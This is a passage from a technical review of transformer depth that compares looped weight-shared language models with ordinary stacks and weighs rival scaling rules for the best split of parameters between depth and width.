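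| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, 2 passes | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, only the middle 4 looped (4 passes) | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, 6 passes | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

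Going from 12 to 24 distinct layers lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, while running the 12 layers twice lowered it by 0.032, about a third as much. Going from 4 to 24 distinct layers lowered it by 0.313 nats, while looping the 4 layers lowered it by 0.141, or 45 per cent as much.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent predicts that doubling the parameters of the 12-layer model will lower its loss by about 0.11 nats, close to the measured 0.098. But the looped model got a third of the measured gain without any new parameters, so a scaling law based on parameters can predict a loss accurately without showing that the parameters caused the improvement.

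Saunshi and colleagues tested four sizes of looped model. Looping recovered 37 to 58 per cent of the full stack's advantage on closed-book questions, 56 to 72 per cent on open-book ones and 77 to 282 per cent on maths. The highest figure means little, because the 12-layer and 24-layer models differed by only 2.6 points. When they compared models at points in training where the losses were equal, the looped models did better on maths and open-book questions and about the same on closed-book ones.

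The model that looped only its middle layers is an exception to the pattern. With half the full stack's layer parameters, it answered almost as many closed-book questions. It had the same number of distinct layers and steps as the model that ran all 12 layers twice, but scored 1.7 points higher on closed-book questions and 6 points lower on maths. These scores have no error estimates, so some of the difference may be chance. If the difference is real, the arrangement of the layers matters as much for recall as the number of parameters.

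### Why sharing weights can help

Every looped model beat the 24-layer model on the primitives. Extra steps cannot explain this because both kinds of model took 24 steps. Repeating the weights probably made the necessary rule easier to learn.

Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between successive blocks of four layers. Its perplexity was 7.38, slightly better than without the penalty, and its scores rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on maths and from 47.5 to 57.2 on primitives. A weaker penalty lowered the primitives score to 42.5, so the effect isn't consistent.

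The weights of successive blocks ended up with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. At that similarity, two vectors of equal length still differ by a fifth of their length. This small difference seems to matter a lot for predicting text, since the model that looped four layers six times had a perplexity of 8.79.

The result is also relevant to the grown models that Kapl and colleagues studied. Those models may have reasoned better because their added layers started out as copies, and their greater use of the later layers could be a side effect.

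### Storing facts and using them

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which run all their layers four times. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much computation per token as one pass through 5.6 billion, so looping saved memory but not computation.

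To find out where the advantage came from, Zhu and colleagues trained much smaller models to memorise invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, showing them each biography 1,000 times. They used the probabilities each model gave to the correct details to calculate how many bits of information it had stored. Models of 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times. Each person's details contain 47.6 bits, so a model needs about 24 parameters per person, with or without looping.

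Looping layers greatly improved accuracy on tasks that required a model to use its stored knowledge. One task was to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression modulo 23 and give only the answer. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model reached 11.0 per cent accuracy when its layers were applied once and 92.2 per cent when they were applied four times. A model with twelve distinct layers reached 34.8 per cent, although it could have implemented the looped model's solution by repeating the three layers' weights four times. Each figure is the best of three runs.

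In another task, models learned facts about relations between 500 fictional people and answered questions that combined three facts. Looped models needed fewer distinct training questions than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model has to learn the same procedure separately at several depths, while a looped model learns it once.

Loops could also help with the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied, because each extra pass lets the model reuse the layers that store the facts, as back-patching did.

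The two studies seem to disagree about recall. Loops did not increase storage in Zhu and colleagues' test, but they raised the closed-book score of Saunshi and colleagues' 4-layer model from 1.8 to 6.7. The storage test measures the upper limit on what a model can store after 1,000 repetitions of each fact. Most facts appear far less often in a language model's training data, so the model may be well below that limit. It also has to interpret the question before it can retrieve the answer. Extra steps could help the model store more of the facts it is trained on and interpret the question.

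### Adding passes after training

Researchers can also change the number of passes in a trained model without changing its weights. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. According to *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), the model has two layers at the start, four that it can run 32 times and two at the end, which makes 132 steps from eight distinct layers. Extra passes improved its results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to the amount of computation a model with 50 billion parameters would use.

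Comparing a model that reuses layers with itself at fewer passes exaggerates the value of extra steps, because its weights were trained for multiple passes. The smaller Ouro model scored 41.2 per cent on MMLU after one pass, 60.4 after two, 66.7 after three and 67.5 after four. An ordinary model with the same number of parameters would probably score well above 41.2 per cent after its single pass.

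The gains also stop near the number of passes used in training. With eight passes, the same model's MMLU score fell to 64.5. The larger Ouro model, after further training on written reasoning, scored 76.4 per cent on a set of olympiad problems with four passes and 39.3 per cent with eight.

Extra passes have not replaced written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that Huginn did much worse on GSM8K when it could not write out its steps, however many passes it made. The logit lens also showed little sign of orderly intermediate results on arithmetic, though the lens can miss them.

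### Loops and added memory

In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) added steps and parameters separately to the same model. Their 12-layer models could repeat each layer up to three, five or seven times, depending on the model, and learned when to stop. Some also had memory banks, which are tables of learned vectors that a layer can look up. Each layer had 1,024 entries of its own, and all layers shared another 512. All the models were trained on 14 billion tokens.

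The table shows the models with up to three passes per layer and the best of three versions with memory. Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigned to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense, bits per byte | Maths, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 200 million | 47.7% | 0.859 | 2.163 |
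| 12 layers, looped | 200 million | 50.1% | 0.813 | 1.687 |
| 36 layers | 332 million | 52.3% | 0.780 | 1.801 |
| 12 layers, looped, with memory | 210 million | 51.1% | 0.794 | 1.616 |
| 36 layers, wider MLPs | 480 million | 53.5% | 0.749 | 1.761 |

Looping helped most on maths, where the 12-layer looped model did better than a model with 36 distinct layers. On commonsense tasks the 36-layer model did better, and allowing more than three passes brought no clear improvement. Frey and colleagues conclude that loops help with using knowledge and that memory supplies some of the missing capacity.

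The evidence for the role of memory is weak. Adding memory improved the maths figure more than the commonsense figure (a drop of 4 per cent against 2 per cent), so it did not specifically help recall. In the other two versions, maths also improved, but commonsense accuracy fell below that of the looped model without memory. The accuracy scores all appear to be multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each benchmark used only 128 questions. If so, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. The commonsense group also includes tasks that depend on reading a passage, so it is a poor measure of stored knowledge.

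The maths result is larger but hard to interpret. Looping gave its biggest improvement on precalculus problems, which a model with 200 million parameters is unlikely to solve. Some of the gain may come from predicting mathematical notation better. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of accuracy scores limits what they can claim about reasoning.

Later layers made more passes than early ones, and the number of passes started to rise only after the loss had fallen to about 3.3 nats. Frey and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers do more complex work. But nothing in training discouraged extra passes, so a layer could repeat many times with little effect on the result. Finding out where looping mattered would require limiting the passes layer by layer.

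### What one extra pass is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of a pass with 116 training runs at six levels of compute. Every model took 20 steps. In the looped models, the first two and last two layers ran once, and the 16 steps between them came from eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. They fitted the loss to

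$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{\big(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{loop}}\big)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ and $N_{\text{loop}}$ are the parameters outside and inside the looped block, $r$ is the number of passes, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Another pass would be worth as much as another distinct block if $\varphi$ were 1, and nothing if it were 0. The fitted value of $\varphi$ was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

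| Passes | Value in distinct blocks | Value of each pass added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 0.18 |

Schwethelm and colleagues summarise this as roughly half a block per pass, an average that includes the first pass, which counts as a whole block by definition. The first extra pass recovers about 38 per cent of a distinct block's value, and later ones recover less. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

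Newer work suggests that the benefit of extra passes is limited, whereas the formula above implies that enough passes could replace any number of distinct blocks. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) fits a law in which the value of looping approaches a ceiling, and this law predicted results for untested numbers of passes more accurately. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also uses a formula with an upper limit, for models that activate only some of their parameters on each token.

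The exponent also depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues used hyper-connections to carry information between passes, but fell to 0.38 when they trained only the last half of the passes directly, a common way to save computation. At 0.65, the first extra pass is worth about 57 per cent of a distinct block. That exponent is probably somewhat too high, because the ordinary model in the comparison did not have hyper-connections. Part of the looped models' disadvantage therefore comes from how information and gradients move between passes rather than from storage.

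### Testing the division between reasoning and recall

If models use their parameters mainly for recall, sharing parameters should harm answers to factual questions more than other predictions. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted separate exponents for different tasks and got 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension. The lower value for factual questions fits this expectation, but the intervals overlap widely. Both values are also higher than the 0.46 for ordinary text, so sharing parameters seems to harm factual answers less than it harms text prediction in general. Distinct weights must therefore do something besides store the kind of facts tested here.

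The results for reasoning were too noisy to fit. In a larger pair of runs with 47 billion training tokens, the model with four passes had a loss 0.081 nats higher than the ordinary one on factual questions, 0.028 higher on maths problems and 0.005 lower on the primitives. This ordering fits the reasoning account, but looping gave no clear advantage even on the primitives, whereas Saunshi and colleagues found large leads. Saunshi and colleagues used about four times as much computation for their full-size models and measured accuracy, while Schwethelm and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

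These gaps could also arise because one kind of model is harder to train than the other. *Loop-μP* (2026) explains that looped and ordinary stacks need different scaling to stay stable. Each block's update should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ in a stack of $m$ distinct blocks, but in proportion to $1/m$ when one block is applied $m$ times. This is probably because repeated weights produce updates in similar directions, which add up instead of partly cancelling. Using the same settings for both could therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. However, Schwethelm and colleagues normalised the stream after each pass and found that the same learning rate was nearly optimal for looped and ordinary models. A poor learning rate would have raised the loss by at most 0.005 nats, much less than the 0.03 to 0.12 nats by which looped models trailed.

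Extra computation is harder to rule out as the cause of the gains. Running a 4-layer model six times uses about six times as much computation per token as running it once, so its lower loss reflects the combined effect of more steps and more computation. A wider model with fewer steps might have lowered the loss as much with the same computation, though it would also have had more parameters. At every computation budget Schwethelm and colleagues tested, their ordinary models had a lower loss than their standard looped models.

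The choice of tasks limits this conclusion most. These studies mostly test reasoning with short word problems, arithmetic and variable lookup, which apply one rule several times. A better test would vary the number of facts and the number of steps independently, and include problems in which every step needs a different operation. Varying the width of the MLPs in looped blocks on such problems would change the amount of storage without changing the number of steps.

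## How loss should change with depth, and what has been measured

A developer with a fixed number of parameters can use them for more layers or wider ones. Rival accounts of what layers do imply different changes in the best depth as models grow, so measuring those changes seems like a good way to test the accounts, but the published answers differ widely. When the number of parameters increases eightfold, one published rule multiplies the best depth by 1.4 and another by 2.6.

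### What each account predicts

In the table, the gap is the part of the loss that further depth could remove at the same width.

| Account | Adding layers at fixed width | Best depth at a fixed number of parameters | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Loss drops at the second layer, then stays flat | Two layers at every size | Gains well beyond two layers |
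| Dependent steps | Each task improves sharply once the model is deep enough for it | Enough layers for the longest common chains | Tasks with few steps gaining as much from late layers as tasks with many |
| Averaging | Gap halves when depth doubles | Grows in proportion to width | Layers doing clearly worse side by side than in sequence |
| Smooth path | Gap falls to a quarter or an eighth when depth doubles | Grows as the square root or cube root of width | Gap still only halving after long training |
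| Limits of training and design | Gains fade early, or loss rises | Depends on the design and the learning rate | The same best depth after better tuning and a better design |
| More parameters | Doubling the depth multiplies the loss by about 0.95 | None, because all shapes do equally well | Repeatable differences between shapes of equal size |

The best of Petty and colleagues' matched models had 5 to 24 layers, which rules out the first row as a full explanation. The best-depth entries for averaging and the smooth path also depend on the assumption that the loss from limited width is inversely proportional to width, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found when they fitted Chinchilla's losses.

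### The best split between width and depth

Let $w$ be the width, $d$ the depth and $P$ the number of parameters in the layers. If averaging is right, the loss has the form

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{w} + \frac{b}{d}, \qquad P = 12\,w^2 d$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model is. At fixed $P$, making the model 1 per cent deeper makes it about half a per cent narrower. The depth term then shrinks by 1 per cent of $b/d$, while the width term grows by half a per cent of $a/w$. At the best shape these changes cancel, so

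$$\frac{b}{d} = \frac12\cdot\frac{a}{w}, \qquad d = \frac{2b}{a}\,w, \qquad w = \left(\frac{aP}{24\,b}\right)^{1/3}$$

The depth term ends up half as large as the width term because parameters grow with the square of the width, so reducing the width term takes more parameters. Depth and width both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. If 24 layers of width 1,024 were the best shape for 302 million parameters, the best shape for eight times as many would be 48 layers of width 2,048, and the loss above $E$ would halve.

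More generally, if the two terms are $a/w^{\alpha}$ and $b/d^{\beta}$, the same argument makes the best depth grow as $w^{\alpha/\beta}$. Liu and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.2 for depth, which give $w^{0.82}$. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan study a mathematical model of regression from examples in the prompt. They derive depth growing as $w^{\nu}$, where $\nu$ measures how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next. Since $\nu$ exceeds 1 whenever the total variance is finite, depth should grow faster than width in that model.

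Liu and colleagues point out that their rule makes loss fall as $P^{-1/3}$, close to the exponent of 0.34 in the original Chinchilla study. This is weak support, since both numbers come from the same models. The Chinchilla models also did not follow the rule, since their depth grew roughly as $w^{0.67}$. The three largest GPT-3 models did have the same proportions, with width about 128 times depth, but their developers chose those shapes and may not have found them to be the best.

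The optimum is also flat. If a model has $x$ times the best depth for its size, the part of its loss above $E$ is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{x} + \dfrac{1}{2x}}{1.5}$$

Twice the best depth gives 1.11, and half the best depth gives 1.14. If limited size adds 0.3 nats to a model's loss, then doubling or halving the best depth adds only another 0.03 or 0.04. Being off by a factor of 1.4 raises the loss by about 0.01, roughly the size of the error estimates on a single large training run, so the best depth will be hard to locate experimentally any more closely than that.

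### A logarithmic rule

The best depth grows much more slowly if the depth term shrinks exponentially, as $b\,e^{-d/k}$. Setting the two changes equal again gives

$$d = k\ln w + k\ln\frac{2bd}{ak}$$

The last term changes slowly, so depth grows roughly with the logarithm of width. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, arrived at a rule of this kind by a different route. They analysed a simplified transformer without softmax, normalisation or nonlinear MLPs, and asked how complicated a dependence between two halves of the input, $A$ and $B$, it could represent. One writes the output as a sum of products,

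$$y = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(A)\,g'_r(B)$$

using as few terms as possible, and calls $R$ the separation rank. With $R=1$, the effect of one half can't depend on what the other half contains except through a common factor. A higher rank allows richer dependence.

Each layer uses the previous layer's output three times, in its queries, keys and values, so the number of input vectors combined in one output roughly triples with every layer. As long as the depth $d$ is below $\log_3 w$, where $w$ is the width, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as $3^d$, and a shallower network would need an enormous width to match it. Above that threshold, the vector is too short to use all the combinations, so the logarithm of the rank grows only in proportion to $w \times d$, and extra depth has no special advantage over extra width.

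Levine and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters. For six pairs of neighbouring depths, they found the width at which the shallower model began to lose to a deeper one of equal size. The results fitted

$$\ln w = 5.039 + 0.0555\,d$$

very closely ($R^2 = 0.998$). By this rule, doubling the width makes another 12 or 13 layers worthwhile, whatever the starting depth.

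The straight line supports the logarithmic form, but the fitted values do not match the theory. A threshold at $\log_3 w$ implies a slope of 1.10, about 20 times the measured one. For a width of 1,024, the theoretical threshold is 6 layers, while the fitted rule gives 34. The theory also did not predict that too much depth could make a model worse. Levine and colleagues found this effect in small models and left it for later work to explain.

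The rule gives 23 layers of width 555 for a model of 125 million parameters and 95 layers of width 30,100 for one of a trillion. If depth and width had grown in proportion from the same starting point, the trillion-parameter model would have 460 layers of width 11,100. Levine and colleagues judged GPT-3, with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, slightly too deep and recommended 80 layers. Their trillion-parameter recommendation is an extrapolation to more than 1,600 times the size of the largest model they trained.

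### From weak dependence to clear differences

Levine and colleagues were responding to a paper by Kaplan and colleagues from earlier in 2020, which reported that shape hardly mattered. Levine and colleagues reproduce that paper's plot of loss against parameters, in which models with more than six layers all lie near one line and shallower models do worse. They object that putting every depth above six on a single curve hides where one depth overtakes another.

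The flat optimum also suggests caution in comparing only two depths, because their losses can be close when one model is too shallow and the other too deep. Kaplan and colleagues' models with 6 and 48 layers differed in loss by less than 3 per cent. Yet if the best depth were about 17 layers, midway between them on a ratio scale, the simple formula would put the size-limited part of their losses 34 and 24 per cent above the best possible.

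Depth had a clearer advantage at equal compute in the Gemstones models. McLeish and colleagues trained each of the 22 models on 350 billion tokens, using a rule that adjusts the learning rate and initial weights to the model's shape. They also repeated training on the first 100 billion tokens at half the learning rate. The rule and the repeated runs make it less likely that a poor learning rate determined the result. However, they trained only three shapes at the larger sizes (one standard, one wide and one deep), which is enough to show that a deep model does better than a standard one but not to locate the best depth.

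McLeish and colleagues also tested how much a fitted scaling law depends on which runs are included. One of their methods estimates the exponent with which the best number of parameters grows with compute. The estimate was 0.46 when they used all of the training data and 0.80 when they used only the period after 120 billion tokens. A law for the best depth is probably at least as sensitive to the choice of data, since the effect being estimated is smaller and the data are of the same kind.

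### The Depth Delusion

Fahim and Karim recommend wide models. They conclude from 30 training runs that the best depth grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.12}$ and the best width as $C^{0.34}$, and that loss rises beyond a critical depth. They compared two models near 7 billion parameters, and the one with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 nats higher than the one with 32. They also compared five shapes at each of two smaller sizes.

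| Layers, about 1.1 billion parameters | Loss | Layers, about 3 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.847 | 16 | 2.553 |
| 24 | 2.821 | 24 | 2.534 |
| 48 | 2.839 | 40 | 2.519 |
| 64 | 2.897 | 56 | 2.585 |
| 80 | 2.978 | 72 | 2.681 |

The loss hardly changes over a wide range of depths, then rises more steeply than the simple formula predicts. Fitting $E + a/w + b/d$ to the models with 12, 24 and 48 layers predicts a loss of 2.87 for the 80-layer model, but the measured loss was 2.98. This is a rough check because three models determine three constants exactly, but it suggests that something besides narrow width raised the loss of the deepest models. All 30 models used the same peak learning rate, which may have been wrong for 80 layers.

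Fahim and Karim's rule is much less secure than the results they draw it from. Their derivation of the two exponents leaves out the penalty for excess depth, so the loss depends on depth and width only through $w^2d$. The two conditions for the optimum are then the same equation, which doesn't determine how to divide the parameters between depth and width. Their final formula also gives 0.28 for both exponents with the values they state, not 0.12 and 0.34.

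They explain the critical depth by gradients that decay exponentially as they travel back to the early layers. Their argument starts from an upper limit on how much a gradient can grow, which does not show that it shrinks. They did measure decay after 1,000 training steps, and found that the distance over which gradients persist grew with width $w$ as $2.06\,w^{0.44}$. They define the critical depth as this distance, which gives 68 layers at a width of 2,816, so the 64-layer model of that width would not be too deep. Their other formula for the critical depth, $2.43 \ln w$, gives 19 layers for the same model. It also gives 19 and 20 layers for their best models at 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had 40 and 32.

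Fahim and Karim's most direct evidence for a critical depth is that, at width 512, their 24-layer model had a loss 0.033 nats higher than their 16-layer model, despite having 25 per cent more parameters. Other irregularities in the same runs are larger. Going from 8 to 16 layers lowered the loss by 0.28 nats at width 1,024 but by only 0.05 at width 1,536. Fahim and Karim trained each shape only once. They used the same random seed for every run, but this does not remove chance differences, because the seed produces different starting weights in models of different shapes.

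Their formula for the loss has a typical error of 0.11 nats, almost as large as the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent on parameter count runs from −0.21 to 0.65, so the fit does not establish that larger models have a lower loss. The individual runs are more informative. In those runs, the best depth at 3 billion parameters is near 40 layers, whereas Levine and colleagues' rule gives 47 layers for a model with 2.7 billion.

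### 152 shapes of small model

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison of shapes in this group of studies. They are a different team from the one that proposed LayerNorm Scaling. They trained models of 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters, adjusting the inner width of the MLPs to match parameter counts within each size to 0.5 per cent. The models processed individual bytes, with a vocabulary of only 256, so embeddings took up few parameters.

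The best depth was 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters, 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million, although it did not rise steadily among the smallest models. Sun and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to all the losses and obtained

$$d_{\text{best}} = 5.3\left(\frac{P}{10^6}\right)^{0.46}$$

which implies that the best width grows as $P^{0.27}$. Here depth grows faster than width, the reverse of Fahim and Karim's conclusion.

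The exponent is uncertain. The fitted curve gives 15 layers at 10 million parameters and 32 at 50 million, fewer than the best models had. Using only the endpoints, 6 layers at the smallest size and 40 at the largest, gives an average exponent of 0.37, close to the cube-root rule. A formula with separate terms for depth and width predicted the losses slightly less accurately overall but chose better shapes. Their loss was on average 0.002 nats higher than that of the best shapes tested, compared with 0.006 for the fitted curve.

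To find out why some shapes do better, Sun and colleagues also measured how sensitive each trained model's output is to small changes in its input. The correlation between loss and this sensitivity across shapes was at least 0.95 at every size from 10 million parameters up, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million. They interpret the sensitivity as amplification of errors, and suggest that a good shape limits it while keeping the computation the task needs. They acknowledge that they have not shown that amplification causes the higher loss, which would require changing amplification without changing the shape.

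### Why the results disagree

The table shows what each rule implies for a model with eight times as many parameters. Fahim and Karim state their rule in terms of compute, but their exponents together imply that depth grows as $P^{0.15}$ and width as $P^{0.43}$.

| Rule | Depth multiplied by | Width multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Levine and colleagues, from 1.3 billion parameters | 1.4 | 2.4 |
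| Shapes of the Chinchilla models | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Loss of $a/w + b/d$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the sizes of the models. Under a logarithmic rule, the best depth grows quickly in small models and slowly in large ones. Between 3.3 and 27 million parameters, Levine and colleagues' rule raises it from 6 layers to 16, a factor of 2.7, which is compatible with the fast growth that Sun and colleagues found at such sizes. Model size does not explain why the depths themselves differ, since at 50 million parameters the rule gives about 20 layers, half as many as Sun and colleagues' best model has. Byte-level models might need some extra layers to assemble letters into words, but nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

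Learning rates are another likely cause. Sun and colleagues say they did not tune training separately for each depth, and neither did Fahim and Karim. But poor tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in DEPTHBENCH the standard design did worse at 32 layers than at 16 even with a tuned learning rate.

Unequal parameter counts matter less. Fahim and Karim's two 7-billion-parameter models differ too little in size to explain their gap in loss, and one passage in the paper even lists the 64-layer model as the larger one. Embeddings could distort the comparison between their small models, which have two embedding matrices and a vocabulary of 50,257. In the 16-layer model of width 512, these matrices hold half of the 102 million parameters. At 1.1 billion parameters, counting embeddings should have favoured depth, because the 80-layer model had about 7 per cent more parameters inside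 its layers than the 12-layer model, but the 80-layer model still had the higher loss.

The studies also differ in what they hold constant and in how long they train their models. McLeish and colleagues compared models at equal compute, whereas the other studies mostly compared them at equal parameter counts. The Gemstones models trained on at least 175 tokens per parameter, while Fahim and Karim's 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 20. If deep models take longer to learn to use their layers, a short run will make them look worse than a long one would.

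### Which accounts the curves can separate

The parameter account is a good approximation, but it can't be exactly right because shape also affects loss. Levine and colleagues trained 11 of their models three times each and found losses stable to the third digit, so chance doesn't explain the differences in loss between shapes. Still, doubling the depth at a fixed parameter count often changes the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat.

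Plotting loss against depth at fixed width is the best way to detect limits on training. A deeper model of the same width can represent everything a shallower one can, because its extra layers could leave their input unchanged. If the deeper model has a higher loss on the training text, and the difference is not due to chance, training has failed to find an available solution that would match the shallower model. Curves at fixed parameter count cannot show this, because the deeper model is also narrower and may be unable to represent the shallower one's solution.

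Averaging and dependent steps are much harder to tell apart. In Fahim and Karim's models of width 512, going from 4 to 8 layers lowered the loss by 0.25 nats and going from 8 to 16 lowered it by 0.11, which is roughly the halving that averaging predicts. Going from 16 to 32 should then have lowered the loss by about 0.05, but the loss didn't fall. Either the text had no more steps for the extra layers to carry out, or the deepest model trained poorly. The doubling from 2 to 4 layers doesn't fit averaging well either, since it lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats.

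The growth of the best depth does not settle the question. Logarithmic growth is consistent with a depth term that shrinks exponentially, which might happen if each group of layers handled a fixed share of the remaining multi-step problems. But a smooth path with independent errors makes the best depth grow as $P^{1/7}$, or about $P^{0.14}$, which is almost the same as Fahim and Karim's $P^{0.15}$. Over an eightfold range of sizes, misjudging the best depth by a factor of 1.4 at one end changes the exponent by 0.16, more than the difference between the exponents of the cube-root rule and Sun and colleagues' fit.

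Average loss can also hide the gains that the step account predicts. If a deeper model lowers the loss by one nat on one token in a hundred, the average falls by only 0.01. McLeish and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy rose with depth among Gemstones models trained with about the same compute, including on many individual benchmarks. They also cite a 2022 study by Tay and colleagues in which model shape strongly affected results after fine-tuning but not perplexity before it. The deeper Gemstones models also had a lower loss, which could have raised their scores on its own, and this weakens the result as evidence for the step account. A fairer test would compare deep and shallow models with the same loss, as Petty and colleagues did for new combinations of words, and vary the number of steps each question requires.
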